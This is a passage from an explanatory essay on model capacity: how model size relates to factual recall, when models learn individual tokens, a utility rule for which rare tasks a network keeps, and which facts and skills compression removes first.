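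Models of the same size can still have very different scores. Li's 90% prediction interval for a model's size extends by a factor of 3.2 either way, so a score typical of 300 billion parameters would fit anything from about 94 to 960 billion. This interval corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy above or below the line, which is far too wide to reveal a small loss of capacity in a single model.

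Part of the spread comes from models declining to answer, which the test counts as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In tier 5, the newer model declined 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. The newer model may well have stored as many facts as the older one.

Li's results also show that a fact about something famous can be rare. Many texts mention a famous bridge, for example, but few give the year it opened. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year only 47%. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%.

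### The critique and the revision

The first version of Li's study made a much bolder claim, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring deducted points for wrong answers. Two outside researchers reran the published code and found that it raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised small models' scores the most, because they guess wrongly more often, and so flattened the line relating accuracy to size. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

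The two researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Many of these were about scientists who share their name with another scientist. After correcting both problems, the researchers estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, but they warned against trusting that figure either.

In the revised version, Li responds to these points by scoring wrong answers as zero, with no further penalty, and removing 89 defective questions from the scoring. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so there is little data to support the fitted line at that end. The estimates for closed models remain weak evidence, but the broad relationship between size and factual recall still held in the critics' checks.

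### No gain at a fixed size

The critics also tried and failed to refute another of Li's results. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, models scored only 0.13 points higher for each month later they were released, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.04 to 0.33, includes zero.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month for models of a fixed size. Improved training methods have evidently made models of the same size much better at reasoning without giving them many more obscure facts. Li's explanation is that a method of reasoning applies to many cases and can be compressed, whereas a fact such as a museum's founding year has to be stored separately.

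The result is consistent with a limit on factual storage but doesn't establish one. Developers' priorities could produce the same pattern. If they spent their effort on mathematics, code and scientific reasoning, and none on obscure facts, recall at a fixed model size would not improve either. The confidence interval also allows a gain of up to 4 points a year.

Results from mixture-of-experts models also suggest that storage matters. These models divide much of the network into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token, so they have far fewer active parameters than total parameters. Among 41 such models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in Li's scores and active parameters for 41%.

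This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have similar numbers of active parameters. In the first version of the study, size estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies show more clearly that parameters unused for most tokens can still store facts. A model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model.

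### Knowledge questions compared with code

Finding out whether facts benefit more from model size than other content does requires testing both. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) compared facts with code in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a fixed compute budget allows either a larger model or more data. With 6 × 10^18 operations, a developer could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens.

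The team trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured their loss on the correct answers in 19 sets of test questions and coding tasks. For each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss. The best size was larger for knowledge questions than for general text, and smaller for code, so knowledge gained more from extra parameters and code from extra data.

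At the smallest budget, the best model size was larger for knowledge than for code, even when each made up the same share of the training mix. The original mix was 58% fact-rich text and only 20% code, so Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code over a similar range. A larger share of either raised the best model size for it, but the size rose faster for knowledge. They suggest that code is easier to compress.

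This is the most direct evidence here that factual knowledge is closer to the margin than other content, and it is based on loss instead of accuracy. But the team only had enough compute to vary the mix at the smallest budget, where the models were tiny by current standards. Code also benefits from size, though less, and programming languages that are rarer in the training text seemed to need more parameters than Python, so rarity may matter for skills as well as for facts.

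### How recent models score

Among the closed models Li tested, which go up to mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 83.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, Claude Fable 5 80.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5%. Li left the Gemini 3 models out of the ranking because one of them was used to help define the tiers. The "Pro" version of GPT-5.5 does more computation before answering, which added less than a point.

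Models can still improve on the harder tiers. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of tier 6 correctly, but the best models answered only 22% to 28% of tier 7 correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Models have little room left to improve on easier factual tests, and Li counts SimpleQA among the benchmarks on which leading models are approaching the maximum score.

Leading models have also saturated GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, so Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, dropped it from its main index in September. The company's current list of tests, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, still includes AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall.

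A model can give a wrong answer even when its weights store the fact. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a study by researchers at Google and the Technion. They found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in their test but could not recall about a third without extra reasoning. With that reasoning, models recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly.

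Reasoning before answering helped much less in Li's test, raising scores by 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, with the largest benefit in tiers 3 and 4 and none in tier 7. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps a model find facts that it has stored weakly but can't supply facts that it never stored. Reasoning would then help more on a test where the models had stored nearly all the facts. Among models near the top of the range, part of the difference in scores on moderately obscure facts may therefore reflect how well they recall facts rather than how many they can store.

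### From accuracy to loss

Larger models answer obscure questions more accurately, but this doesn't show how much of the loss comes from those facts. The loss on a single fact can fall without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model raises the probability of "Szentes" as a novelist's birthplace from 1% to 30% but still gives another town 40%. Its top answer is wrong both times, but its loss on the town's name has fallen by 3.4 nats.

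How often the facts appear makes a bigger difference. Li's overall score weights seven tiers equally, however rarely ordinary text states the facts in them, while a fact affects the loss only when it comes up. The corrected formula for Chinchilla, extrapolated well beyond the models used to fit it, predicts that going from 70 to 700 billion parameters on the same data would lower the loss by about 0.045 nats per token. Suppose each fact that the larger model newly learns lowers the loss by 4 nats whenever it appears. If one token in 1,000 completed such a fact, these facts would account for 0.004 nats per token, or 9% of the improvement, and if one in 100 did, they would account for 89%. A 16-point rise in accuracy is compatible with either figure, and none of these studies measured how often such facts appear.

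The same figures do limit how many facts the larger model could have gained. A fact that appears 100 times in Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens appears once every 14 billion tokens on average. If facts this rare accounted for the entire improvement in loss, the larger model could have gained only about 160 million of them, because any more would have lowered the loss further. At 7.6 bits per fact and 1 bit per parameter, they would fill about 1.2 billion of the 630 billion added parameters. Even if storage capacity fell 20-fold, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with junk-filled text, they would need only about 24 billion. Either large models store facts far less efficiently than the small networks in these experiments, or most of their added parameters do something other than store facts of this kind.

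## Rare skills and long-range patterns

Most of a larger model's added parameters may therefore hold skills that are seldom needed to predict text, or patterns that run across long passages, rather than obscure facts. For example, to predict a story well, a model has to track that a character heard a lie three pages earlier and will act on it. Cases like this can be as rare as an obscure fact. If they make up much of the tail, premise 3 is too narrow, because a network with too little capacity might lose a way of reasoning rather than a fact such as a minor novelist's birthplace.

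### When a model learns each token

Wang's team tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, across more than 110 training runs. For a typical token, the loss stayed on a plateau, fell over a fairly short stretch of training and then leveled off again. The team fitted each token's history with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

loss at step t = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

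The learning time τ is the step at which the loss has fallen halfway, and λ sets how sudden the fall is. For example, a token whose loss falls from 5 nats to 1 has a drop of 4 nats and reaches 3 nats at its learning time.

The average loss over all text nevertheless declines smoothly, roughly as a power law. Wang's team attributes this to how the times at which models learn different tokens are distributed. Models learn many tokens early and fewer later, and this decrease also roughly follows a power law. When the researchers aligned the falls in loss by learning time, the falls had much the same shape. How fast the average loss declines therefore depends mainly on how many tokens the model is learning at that point. A curve calculated from the learning times and a single shared shape closely matched the measured decline.

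Most of the runs varied the amount of data or the model size rather than training time. Fifty trained a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens. Another sixty trained models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. For those sixty, a token's "learning time" is the model size at which its loss falls. The distribution of learning times had a long tail in every case.

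The median fall was also similar across kinds of text, at 0.79 nats in English reference material, 0.81 in reasoning text and 0.86 in code. The make-up of the tail therefore depends mostly on how many tokens of each kind it contains.

### What models learn late

Wang's team also sorted tokens by type. Tokens in books, papers and general web pages had the earliest average learning times, followed by those in mathematics and reference material, then those in reasoning, question-and-answer text and code. Learning times were also later for rare tokens and for tokens that depend on distant text. To measure this dependence, the researchers found the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave the model 90% of its full predictive performance. Tokens that needed a longer stretch had later learning times, and this trend continued past 256 tokens.

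This is evidence against a tail made up only of obscure facts, because reference text, which probably holds many of those facts, came before code and reasoning. But the breakdown covers training steps, not model sizes. A model may learn a token late because it needs more examples, in which case extra parameters would help little. This may be true of code, since Roberts and colleagues found that code gained more from data and factual knowledge gained more from parameters. The order also depends on how much of each kind of text is in the training mix. Code also includes arbitrary names as well as logic.

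An experiment with invented arithmetic removes some of these doubts. The team trained a small network on 51 million expressions of addition, subtraction and multiplication, each with one of 23 values as its answer. The expressions came in ten equally common lengths and required no facts about the world. The network still mastered the shortest first and the longest last, so the number of steps was enough to make it learn some answers later than others.

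Any particular long expression was rarer because there are far more long ones. Wang's team thinks natural language has a long tail for much the same reason. Simple patterns combine into more numerous complicated ones, each of which appears less often. Suppose each level of complexity has ten times as many patterns as the level below, and each pattern appears a tenth as often. Every level then accounts for the same amount of text, and the frequencies follow a power law like Zipf's.

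A model can predict a token reliably only after it has learned every pattern the token depends on, so the token's learning time is set by the pattern that takes longest to learn. This makes some tokens hard to classify. For example, the answer to a physics exercise may depend on both the density of mercury and several steps of algebra, and a model that lacks either will probably get it wrong.

### The utility rule

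Huang and colleagues studied the effect of size more directly. The simplified network behind their ranking result learns a mixture of tasks, usually 32. In each one it has to predict a set of numbers from several separate features of its input, and each feature explains part of the variance in those numbers. All the features have to pass through one shared layer, whose width N is the number of features it can carry. Each feature has a utility:

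utility = frequency of the task × variance that the feature explains

The theorem is that the network with the lowest loss carries the N features with the highest utilities. Features of different tasks do not overlap, so the remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of all the features that the layer does not carry. That sum is smallest when the missing features are the least useful ones. (The layer could also carry blends of features, but a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Ky Fan shows that no blend does better.)

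Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and that the features of both explain variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The ranking begins like this:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
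| 5 | Rare task, first feature | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task. A fifth neuron would remove 61% of the error on that task, but that reduction is only 3% of the total loss of a network with no features.

In the simulations, the losses of networks of different widths closely matched the rule, and training up to ten times longer did not lower them. Rarity alone did not determine what networks learned first. When Huang's team gave some tasks two important features and others as many as twelve, networks sometimes learned part of a rarer task before the finer details of a more common one.

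The formula applies equally to facts and skills, but general methods have an advantage because they help with many different problems, while a date helps only where it comes up. The skills near the margin should therefore be narrow, or complicated ones whose benefit is spread thinly over many features.

### How small networks forget rare tasks

The theorem describes the best possible network, which training might not find. In one simulation, the rarest task made up only 0.25% of the examples, so the network had to learn it from infrequent updates. Huang and colleagues found that whether those updates last depends on the network's width.

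An update for a common task changes the shared layer only to the extent that the network still gets that task wrong. The team proves a limit on the size of these updates:

size of common-task update ≤ 2 × √(u × r)

Here u is the utility of the most valuable common feature, and r is the part of the common tasks' loss that remains. A wide network soon has enough features for the common tasks, so r is small, updates for those tasks are weak, and the features of rare tasks survive from one example to the next. In a narrow network r stays large, and updates for common tasks keep overwriting what the network has just learned about a rare one. The network briefly learns the rare task, forgets it and starts again from almost nothing. Huang's team calls this an update-and-forget loop.

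A single neuron shared by two tasks shows how fast the forgetting can be. Picture the neuron as an arrow that points toward the common task's feature, with the rare task's feature at a right angle to it. If a rare example turns the arrow by a small angle θ₀, the angle left after G common examples is about

θ = θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

where η is the step size of training. With a step size of 0.01, about 14% of the turn remains after 100 common examples and practically none after 1,000.

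Training keeps a rare feature only if its utility is higher than that of the common feature that would otherwise use the same neuron. In the table above, the fourth neuron carries a common feature with a utility of 0.059. The rare feature's utility is 0.050, so training would restore the common feature whenever the rare one replaced it. For a fifth neuron, the best remaining common feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the rare feature stays. If a second policy took over the fifth neuron, the original task would have only four neurons, as in the narrower network, and training would not keep the rare feature.

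Huang's team tested the loop by withholding a rare task, in one case for 1,280 steps, and then supplying many examples at once, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

### Two artificial tasks in OLMo models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and mixed in examples of two artificial tasks. For these tasks, they gave each of 100 unrelated tokens a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means true, so the number for "address" is smaller.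 In the addition task, the third token is the one whose number is the sum of the other two, ignoring the hundreds.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on only half of them. Memorizing those pairs would not help with the other half, so a model that succeeds on the other half has learned the hidden order or the arithmetic. The frequency of the examples ranged from 7.8 × 10^-3 to 2.4 × 10^-8, or roughly 1,000 in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a run of 50,000 batches would contain about 5,000 examples, an average of one for each training pair.

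The larger models learned the tasks at much lower example frequencies than the smaller ones did, and also solved pairs they had not trained on. On the addition task, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies showed grokking, a late jump from memorizing pairs to solving new ones. Models had a higher loss on the comparison task when 100 examples appeared together every 100 batches than when one appeared in each batch.

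The team also measured the interference. For neurons involved in the comparison task, they estimated how the weights would have to move to improve performance on the task, then calculated the cosine similarity between that direction and the updates from ordinary text. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09, so ordinary text kept shifting these neurons along the task's direction by chance. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it was 0.00008 ± 0.02. When a batch did contain examples of the task, the whole update had a similarity of 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in one with 300 million.

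Some of this difference may arise because random directions are closer to perpendicular in a larger network. The proposed explanation includes that extra room, so this effect does not count against it.

Huang's team describes these results as supporting evidence. They did not test larger models, models trained on far more data than usual for their size, or extremely rare tasks. They also accept that large models may have other advantages, such as learning more from each example. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* mentions a rival theory from an MIT team, based on superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. If that is how large models store rare content, limited capacity might blur many features slightly instead of removing the least useful ones.

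The OLMo runs are also limited because the researchers chose both the tasks and their frequencies. The runs are good evidence that a rare skill can be marginal content, but they cannot show how much of the tail of ordinary text consists of such skills.

### Branwen's argument about the last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the remaining loss is mostly about reasoning. Branwen describes how a model's loss falls as it learns. A model with no knowledge needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, spelling to 3 or 4, and words that often occur together to under 3. At about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, each improvement is smaller and takes more training, because the errors are rarer and the relevant text lies further back.

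One of Branwen's examples is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. A model that guessed between the two would add one bit of loss, but averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. If a story describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, Branwen estimates that the error adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

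Branwen estimates that people can predict English at about 0.7 bits per character. To reach that level, Branwen argues, a model would have to get right everything it still gets wrong about cause and effect, people's intentions and the direction of an argument. Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest" and compares them to decisions in a person's life. Nearly everyone handles the routine ones well, but a single bad choice among millions can put someone in prison.

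Wang's models learned short-range patterns first and long-range patterns, reasoning and code later, which fits this account. The human benchmark has held up less well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.334 nats per byte, which is only about 0.48 bits per byte, or roughly per character of English. The comparison with people is loose because the texts differ. A model might also beat people at predicting text partly because it has learned more names, dates and stock phrases than any person, so a loss below the human level need not reflect deeper reasoning.

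The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that perfect prediction would require a large fraction of human abilities but doubted that models would gain them soon. The post suggested that the abilities people care about might all lie in the last small part of the loss, too small to detect without much larger test sets. It also predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning. That prediction turned out to be wrong, although much of the improvement in later models came from training aimed specifically at reasoning.

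nost also argued that extra capacity goes first to whatever a model does worst, because the loss penalizes very bad predictions so heavily. The utility rule agrees only in part. Returns do diminish on common tasks, which is why a rare task eventually earns a neuron. But the rule also multiplies by frequency, and Huang's small models left rare tasks unlearned however badly they did on them.

### The case that the gain is mostly facts

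Branwen's essay itself contains the most serious objection, which is that a model might keep lowering its loss by "absorbing more and more literal data and facts" without ever learning to reason. Branwen considered this objection answered because GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which its smaller predecessor largely could not do. That is a fair point about GPT-3, but it does not follow that the next small reduction in a much stronger model's loss would also come from learning skills.

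*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which measured how well models recall scholarly references, gives the objection some support. Larger models extended their recall to more obscure topics instead of improving evenly across all topics. A formula based only on a model's size and the amount of training text on the topic explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models, and the pattern held for a wider set of 38.

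*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares factual knowledge with skills. Models with lower training loss also had lower loss on trivia questions. On two sets of programming problems, however, loss fell up to a point as training loss decreased, and then rose. Most of the models trained on 125 billion tokens, which is little by current standards, but extending one run to a trillion tokens improved mathematical reasoning only slightly.

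Developers also have good reason to move useful skills away from the margin. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a skill to the training text might be more efficient than enlarging the model. The industrial training mix that Wang's team used already included mathematics, reasoning and code. Few developers would add examples of obscure facts, such as the founding years of small museums. The extra examples therefore raise the utility of useful skills and leave obscure facts near the bottom of the ranking. This would also fit Li's finding that models of a given size have become much better at science questions but hardly any better at obscure facts.

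The added parameters that do not store very rare facts could hold skills, but they could also hold moderately rare facts or weak patterns in common words.

### Telling skills from facts

Comparing a small and a large model token by token on ordinary text would show where the large model's advantage comes from. Wherever the large model did better, researchers could put the relevant fact in the small model's prompt. If that closed the gap, the advantage was knowledge. They could also cut off the earlier text for both models. If that closed the gap, the large model had been making better use of context, as Oh and colleagues found was partly true for rare words. Any gap that remained after both tests might come from reasoning, or from regularities too subtle to write into a prompt. The sixty models that Wang's team trained at different sizes would suit a first attempt, since the team has already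 identified the tokens whose loss falls only in the larger ones.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) includes a small comparison of this kind, between models with 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Both models scored the same 11 worked solutions to mathematics problems, each more than 10,000 tokens long. The researchers listed the words to which the larger model gave a log probability more than 1 higher than the smaller model did, and ranked them by frequency. Words that signal a change of strategy, a correction or a second look at an earlier result stood out. The average gap per token was 0.44 on a detective-style logic puzzle and 0.16 on a simpler algebra problem.

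On this text, larger models were better at predicting the turning points of an argument. But worked mathematics contains few obscure facts, and ranking by frequency favors common words over names that occur once. The same comparison on web pages could give a very different list.

### What losing a rare skill would cost

Given the current evidence, the tail is best treated as a mixture, so displacement could do more harm than the loss suggests. When someone asks a model to find a subtle error in a long contract, the model needs an ability that hardly any sentence on the web requires. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly argues that minor changes in loss could be disproportionately valuable.

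In a comment on nost's post, the researcher janus shows how small differences in per-token accuracy build up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and any wrong token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time completes the task in 37% of attempts, and one that gets each right 99.9% of the time completes it in 90%. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss on that token by 0.009 nats. If one token in 1,000 of the training text belonged to such tasks, the average loss would fall by 9 millionths of a nat.

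About 2,300 facts like the novelist's birthplace, each mentioned once per billion tokens, together lower the training loss by 9 millionths of a nat, the same amount as the final gain in reliability on the 100-token task. Few users would ever ask about any of those facts if a second policy displaced them, but displacing the gain in reliability would take the model from failing one attempt in ten to failing nearly two in three. This calculation overstates the harm for models that can find and correct their own mistakes. It also assumes that errors are independent, and if they clustered in a few attempts, more attempts would succeed.

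## What a model gives up when capacity is short

Premise 2 is that a network short of capacity gives up its least valuable content first. Huang and colleagues proved this for the best possible version of one simplified network. Two other mathematical models also predict such an order, and researchers have tested something close to it by removing capacity from trained language models.

### Knowledge as a ranked list of pieces

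Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, imagined a learner that stores every example it receives and makes an error only on an item that has not appeared before. If item i makes up a share θ_i of the data, the learner still lacks it after n examples with probability (1 − θ_i)^n. The expected error is therefore

error after n examples = Σ θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n

After 1,000 examples, the learner has almost certainly seen any item that makes up 1% of the data. There is a 37% chance that it has not seen an item with a frequency of one in 1,000. It has not seen nearly all the items with a frequency of one in 100,000, but each of those very rarely causes an error. After n examples, most of the error comes from items with a frequency near 1/n, so the remaining error shifts toward rarer items as the data grow. If frequencies follow a power law, θ_i ∝ 1/i^(1+α), the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). With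 α = 1, for example, four times as much data halves the error.

Hutter's learner has unlimited storage and is short only of data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied a similar idea to network size. They assumed that knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces called quanta, such as facts or algorithms, and that a network either has a piece or lacks it. Some pieces reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The frequencies with which the pieces help prediction follow a power law.

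Suppose piece k helps on a share p_k of tokens, with p_k = 1/(Z × k^(1+α)), where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Having the piece lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. If every piece takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has the first n = N/C pieces, and its loss is

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...) ≈ a + (b − a)/(αZ) × n^(−α)

The sum covers the pieces the network lacks. It shrinks as a power of n, and therefore of N, like the size term in Hoffmann's formula.

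A slightly smaller network lacks the last pieces on the larger network's list. Suppose each piece takes 100 parameters and α = 1. A network with 1,000 parameters has ten pieces. The first helps on 61% of tokens, the second on 15% and the tenth on 0.6%. A network with 900 parameters would lack only the tenth, so its loss would be higher by 0.6% of the difference between b and a. Losing one of the ten pieces at random would raise the loss by 9.4% of that difference on average, about 15 times as much.

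Michaud's team tested the model on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each, a network had to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Networks with more neurons solved more subtasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest. But the results were noisier when the team varied network size than when it varied the amount of data, perhaps because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. The order was therefore less strict in the case that premise 2 describes.

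The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at just one, so most predictions seem to draw on many pieces. The team also grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, putting together those that would change the weights in similar ways. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

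### Pieces of different sizes

As *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out, this model gives every task the same fixed number of parameters. Real pieces surely differ, and then the ranking depends on how much loss a piece removes per parameter. The numbers below are invented, except that the birthplace and the punctuation rule lower the loss by about as much as in the earlier examples:

| Piece | Average loss removed, in billionths of a nat | Parameters needed | Loss removed per parameter |
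|---|---|---|---|
| A common punctuation rule | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The capital of France | 400 | 8 | 50 |
| A common method of arithmetic | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| A minor novelist's birthplace | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| A rarely needed method of reasoning | 500 | 5,000 | 0.1 |

The birthplace removes the least loss in total, but the network would drop the method of reasoning first. Dropping the method frees 5,000 parameters and adds 500 billionths of a nat to the loss. To free as many parameters, the network would have to drop 625 birthplaces, which would add 2,500 billionths. Because an obscure fact takes few parameters to store, a network may drop a skill that takes many before it drops a fact that hardly anyone needs.

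When a general rule can replace many separate facts, though, a network with little spare capacity is more likely to learn the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks on division modulo a prime number, where a network can either store the answers one by one or learn the rule. They also measured how long networks take to memorize random answers. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when the answers would fill a tenth of the network's capacity and about 3,100 when they would fill half. Small networks learned the rule without memorizing first, even when they had enough room to store every answer, while larger ones tended to memorize first.

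Pieces can also depend on one another. Michaud's team left this dependence out of their model and named it as a limitation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later evidence of it, including language models that learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) extends Hutter's approach to data with nested structure, where working out the first hidden level makes the rest much easier to learn. The value of a basic piece then includes the value of everything built on it, so a network short of capacity should lose a narrow combination of skills before it loses any of the components.

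### Facts and abilities in compressed models

Developers compress trained models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantization (unrelated to Michaud's quanta) stores the weights at lower precision. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Each method reduces capacity, so the content that disappears first is a clue to what was marginal.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than a twentieth:

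| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering questions with supporting text in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Answering from a text that contradicts what the model has learned | 70% |
| Learning a classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

Jin's team conjectures that the parameters needed to store facts grow in proportion to the number of independent facts, while a small set of weights may handle many kinds of learning from the prompt. If so, a model short of capacity would be more likely to give up facts than general abilities. But the experiment did not separate rare facts from common ones or test long chains of reasoning.

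A newer comparison that did test reasoning seems to reverse the order. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compressed Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and measured how much of its original score it kept on each kind of test:

| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 84% | 40% | 73% |
| Pruning half the weights (SparseGPT) | 86% | 48% | 88% |
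| Storing weights in 4 bits (AWQ) | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Storing weights in 4 bits (GPTQ) | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Removing half the layers, then distilling (Minitron) | 92% | 47% | 49% |

The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, however, and a model that has forgotten everything can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the Wanda-pruned model's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, so it kept 43% of its original lead over guessing. It kept 25% of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems whose answers are hard to guess. Correcting for guessing therefore makes the gap between the two tests much narrower but doesn't close it. Small errors also build up over the steps of a worked solution, which can lower the GSM8K score further. Academic multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of the obscure facts at issue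 in premise 3.

The order also depends on the compression method. Pruning methods such as Wanda use a sample of text to decide which weights matter, and von Rad's team chose a sample suited to reasoning and improved pruned models' reasoning by up to 50%. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that pruned models did reasonably well on GSM8K, which developers often use for retraining after pruning, but often produced nonsense on other tests. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025), the highest-scoring compressed model was DeepSeek's R1 with its weights cut to an average of 2.51 bits, whereas removing half the weights made reasoning models unusable. Some of the apparent order of value therefore comes from the sample text or the retraining data.

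### Rare and common facts

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and asked them about subjects of high, medium and low popularity. The compressed models remained most accurate on popular subjects, but they kept a larger fraction of their original accuracy on obscure ones. This relative result is the opposite of what we would expect if obscure facts were marginal, because compression should then remove them before well-known ones. When pruning removed half the weights in a regular pattern, the fraction of accuracy kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for obscure subjects than for all subjects together. The groups differed little from the overall figure with 4-bit weights, and their order was less consistent on a second set of questions.

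Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, attribute this result to how Wu's team grouped the questions. The team sorted them by the popularity of the subject and did not limit the comparison to facts the intact model knew. Wang and Bagci damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Three were ordinary compression methods and four were random, such as adding noise to all the weights or silencing neurons. They tracked the facts each intact model had known and counted how often the answers appear in a large collection of training text.

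Facts with rare answers failed first under all seven kinds of damage. The correlation between an answer's frequency and the fact's survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions, but only 0.08 in a control task where the prompt supplied the answer. Among countries with equally common capitals, the country's frequency in the text made little difference, which would explain why grouping facts by subject gave a different result.

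This supports premise 3, with a complication. The frequency of the answer predicted which facts survived, and that is closer to token frequency than to fact frequency. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually gave one that appears more often than the right one. A damaged model might therefore still answer "Paris" for the forgotten chemist, because Paris is a common answer, but lose a better documented fact with an unusual answer. Capitals are also well documented compared with the birthplaces of minor novelists, so the study did not test the rarest facts.

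Rarity also mattered less than the kind of task. The share of ability that survived differed by 17 percentage points between the most common and rarest quarters of answers, and by 33 points between the tasks that the intact models performed most and least securely. Addition became more fragile with each extra number, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. Longer tasks such as writing code did not rank consistently.

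### From pruning to displacement

Pruning removes weights after training has finished. Displacement happens during training, while the remaining weights keep learning, so a network that lost something valuable could relearn it in place of something less valuable. Displacement should therefore remove the least valuable things first more consistently than pruning does.

Jin's team compared separately trained models and found that training with fewer parameters had similar effects to removing parameters later, both on answering from memory and on answering from text in the prompt. In the OPT family, going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion lowered accuracy on questions from memory by more than a twentieth. When the prompt included supporting text, even going down to 6.7 billion lowered accuracy by no more than a twentieth. The closest comparable evidence on rare and common facts is that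 smaller models answer fewer obscure questions.

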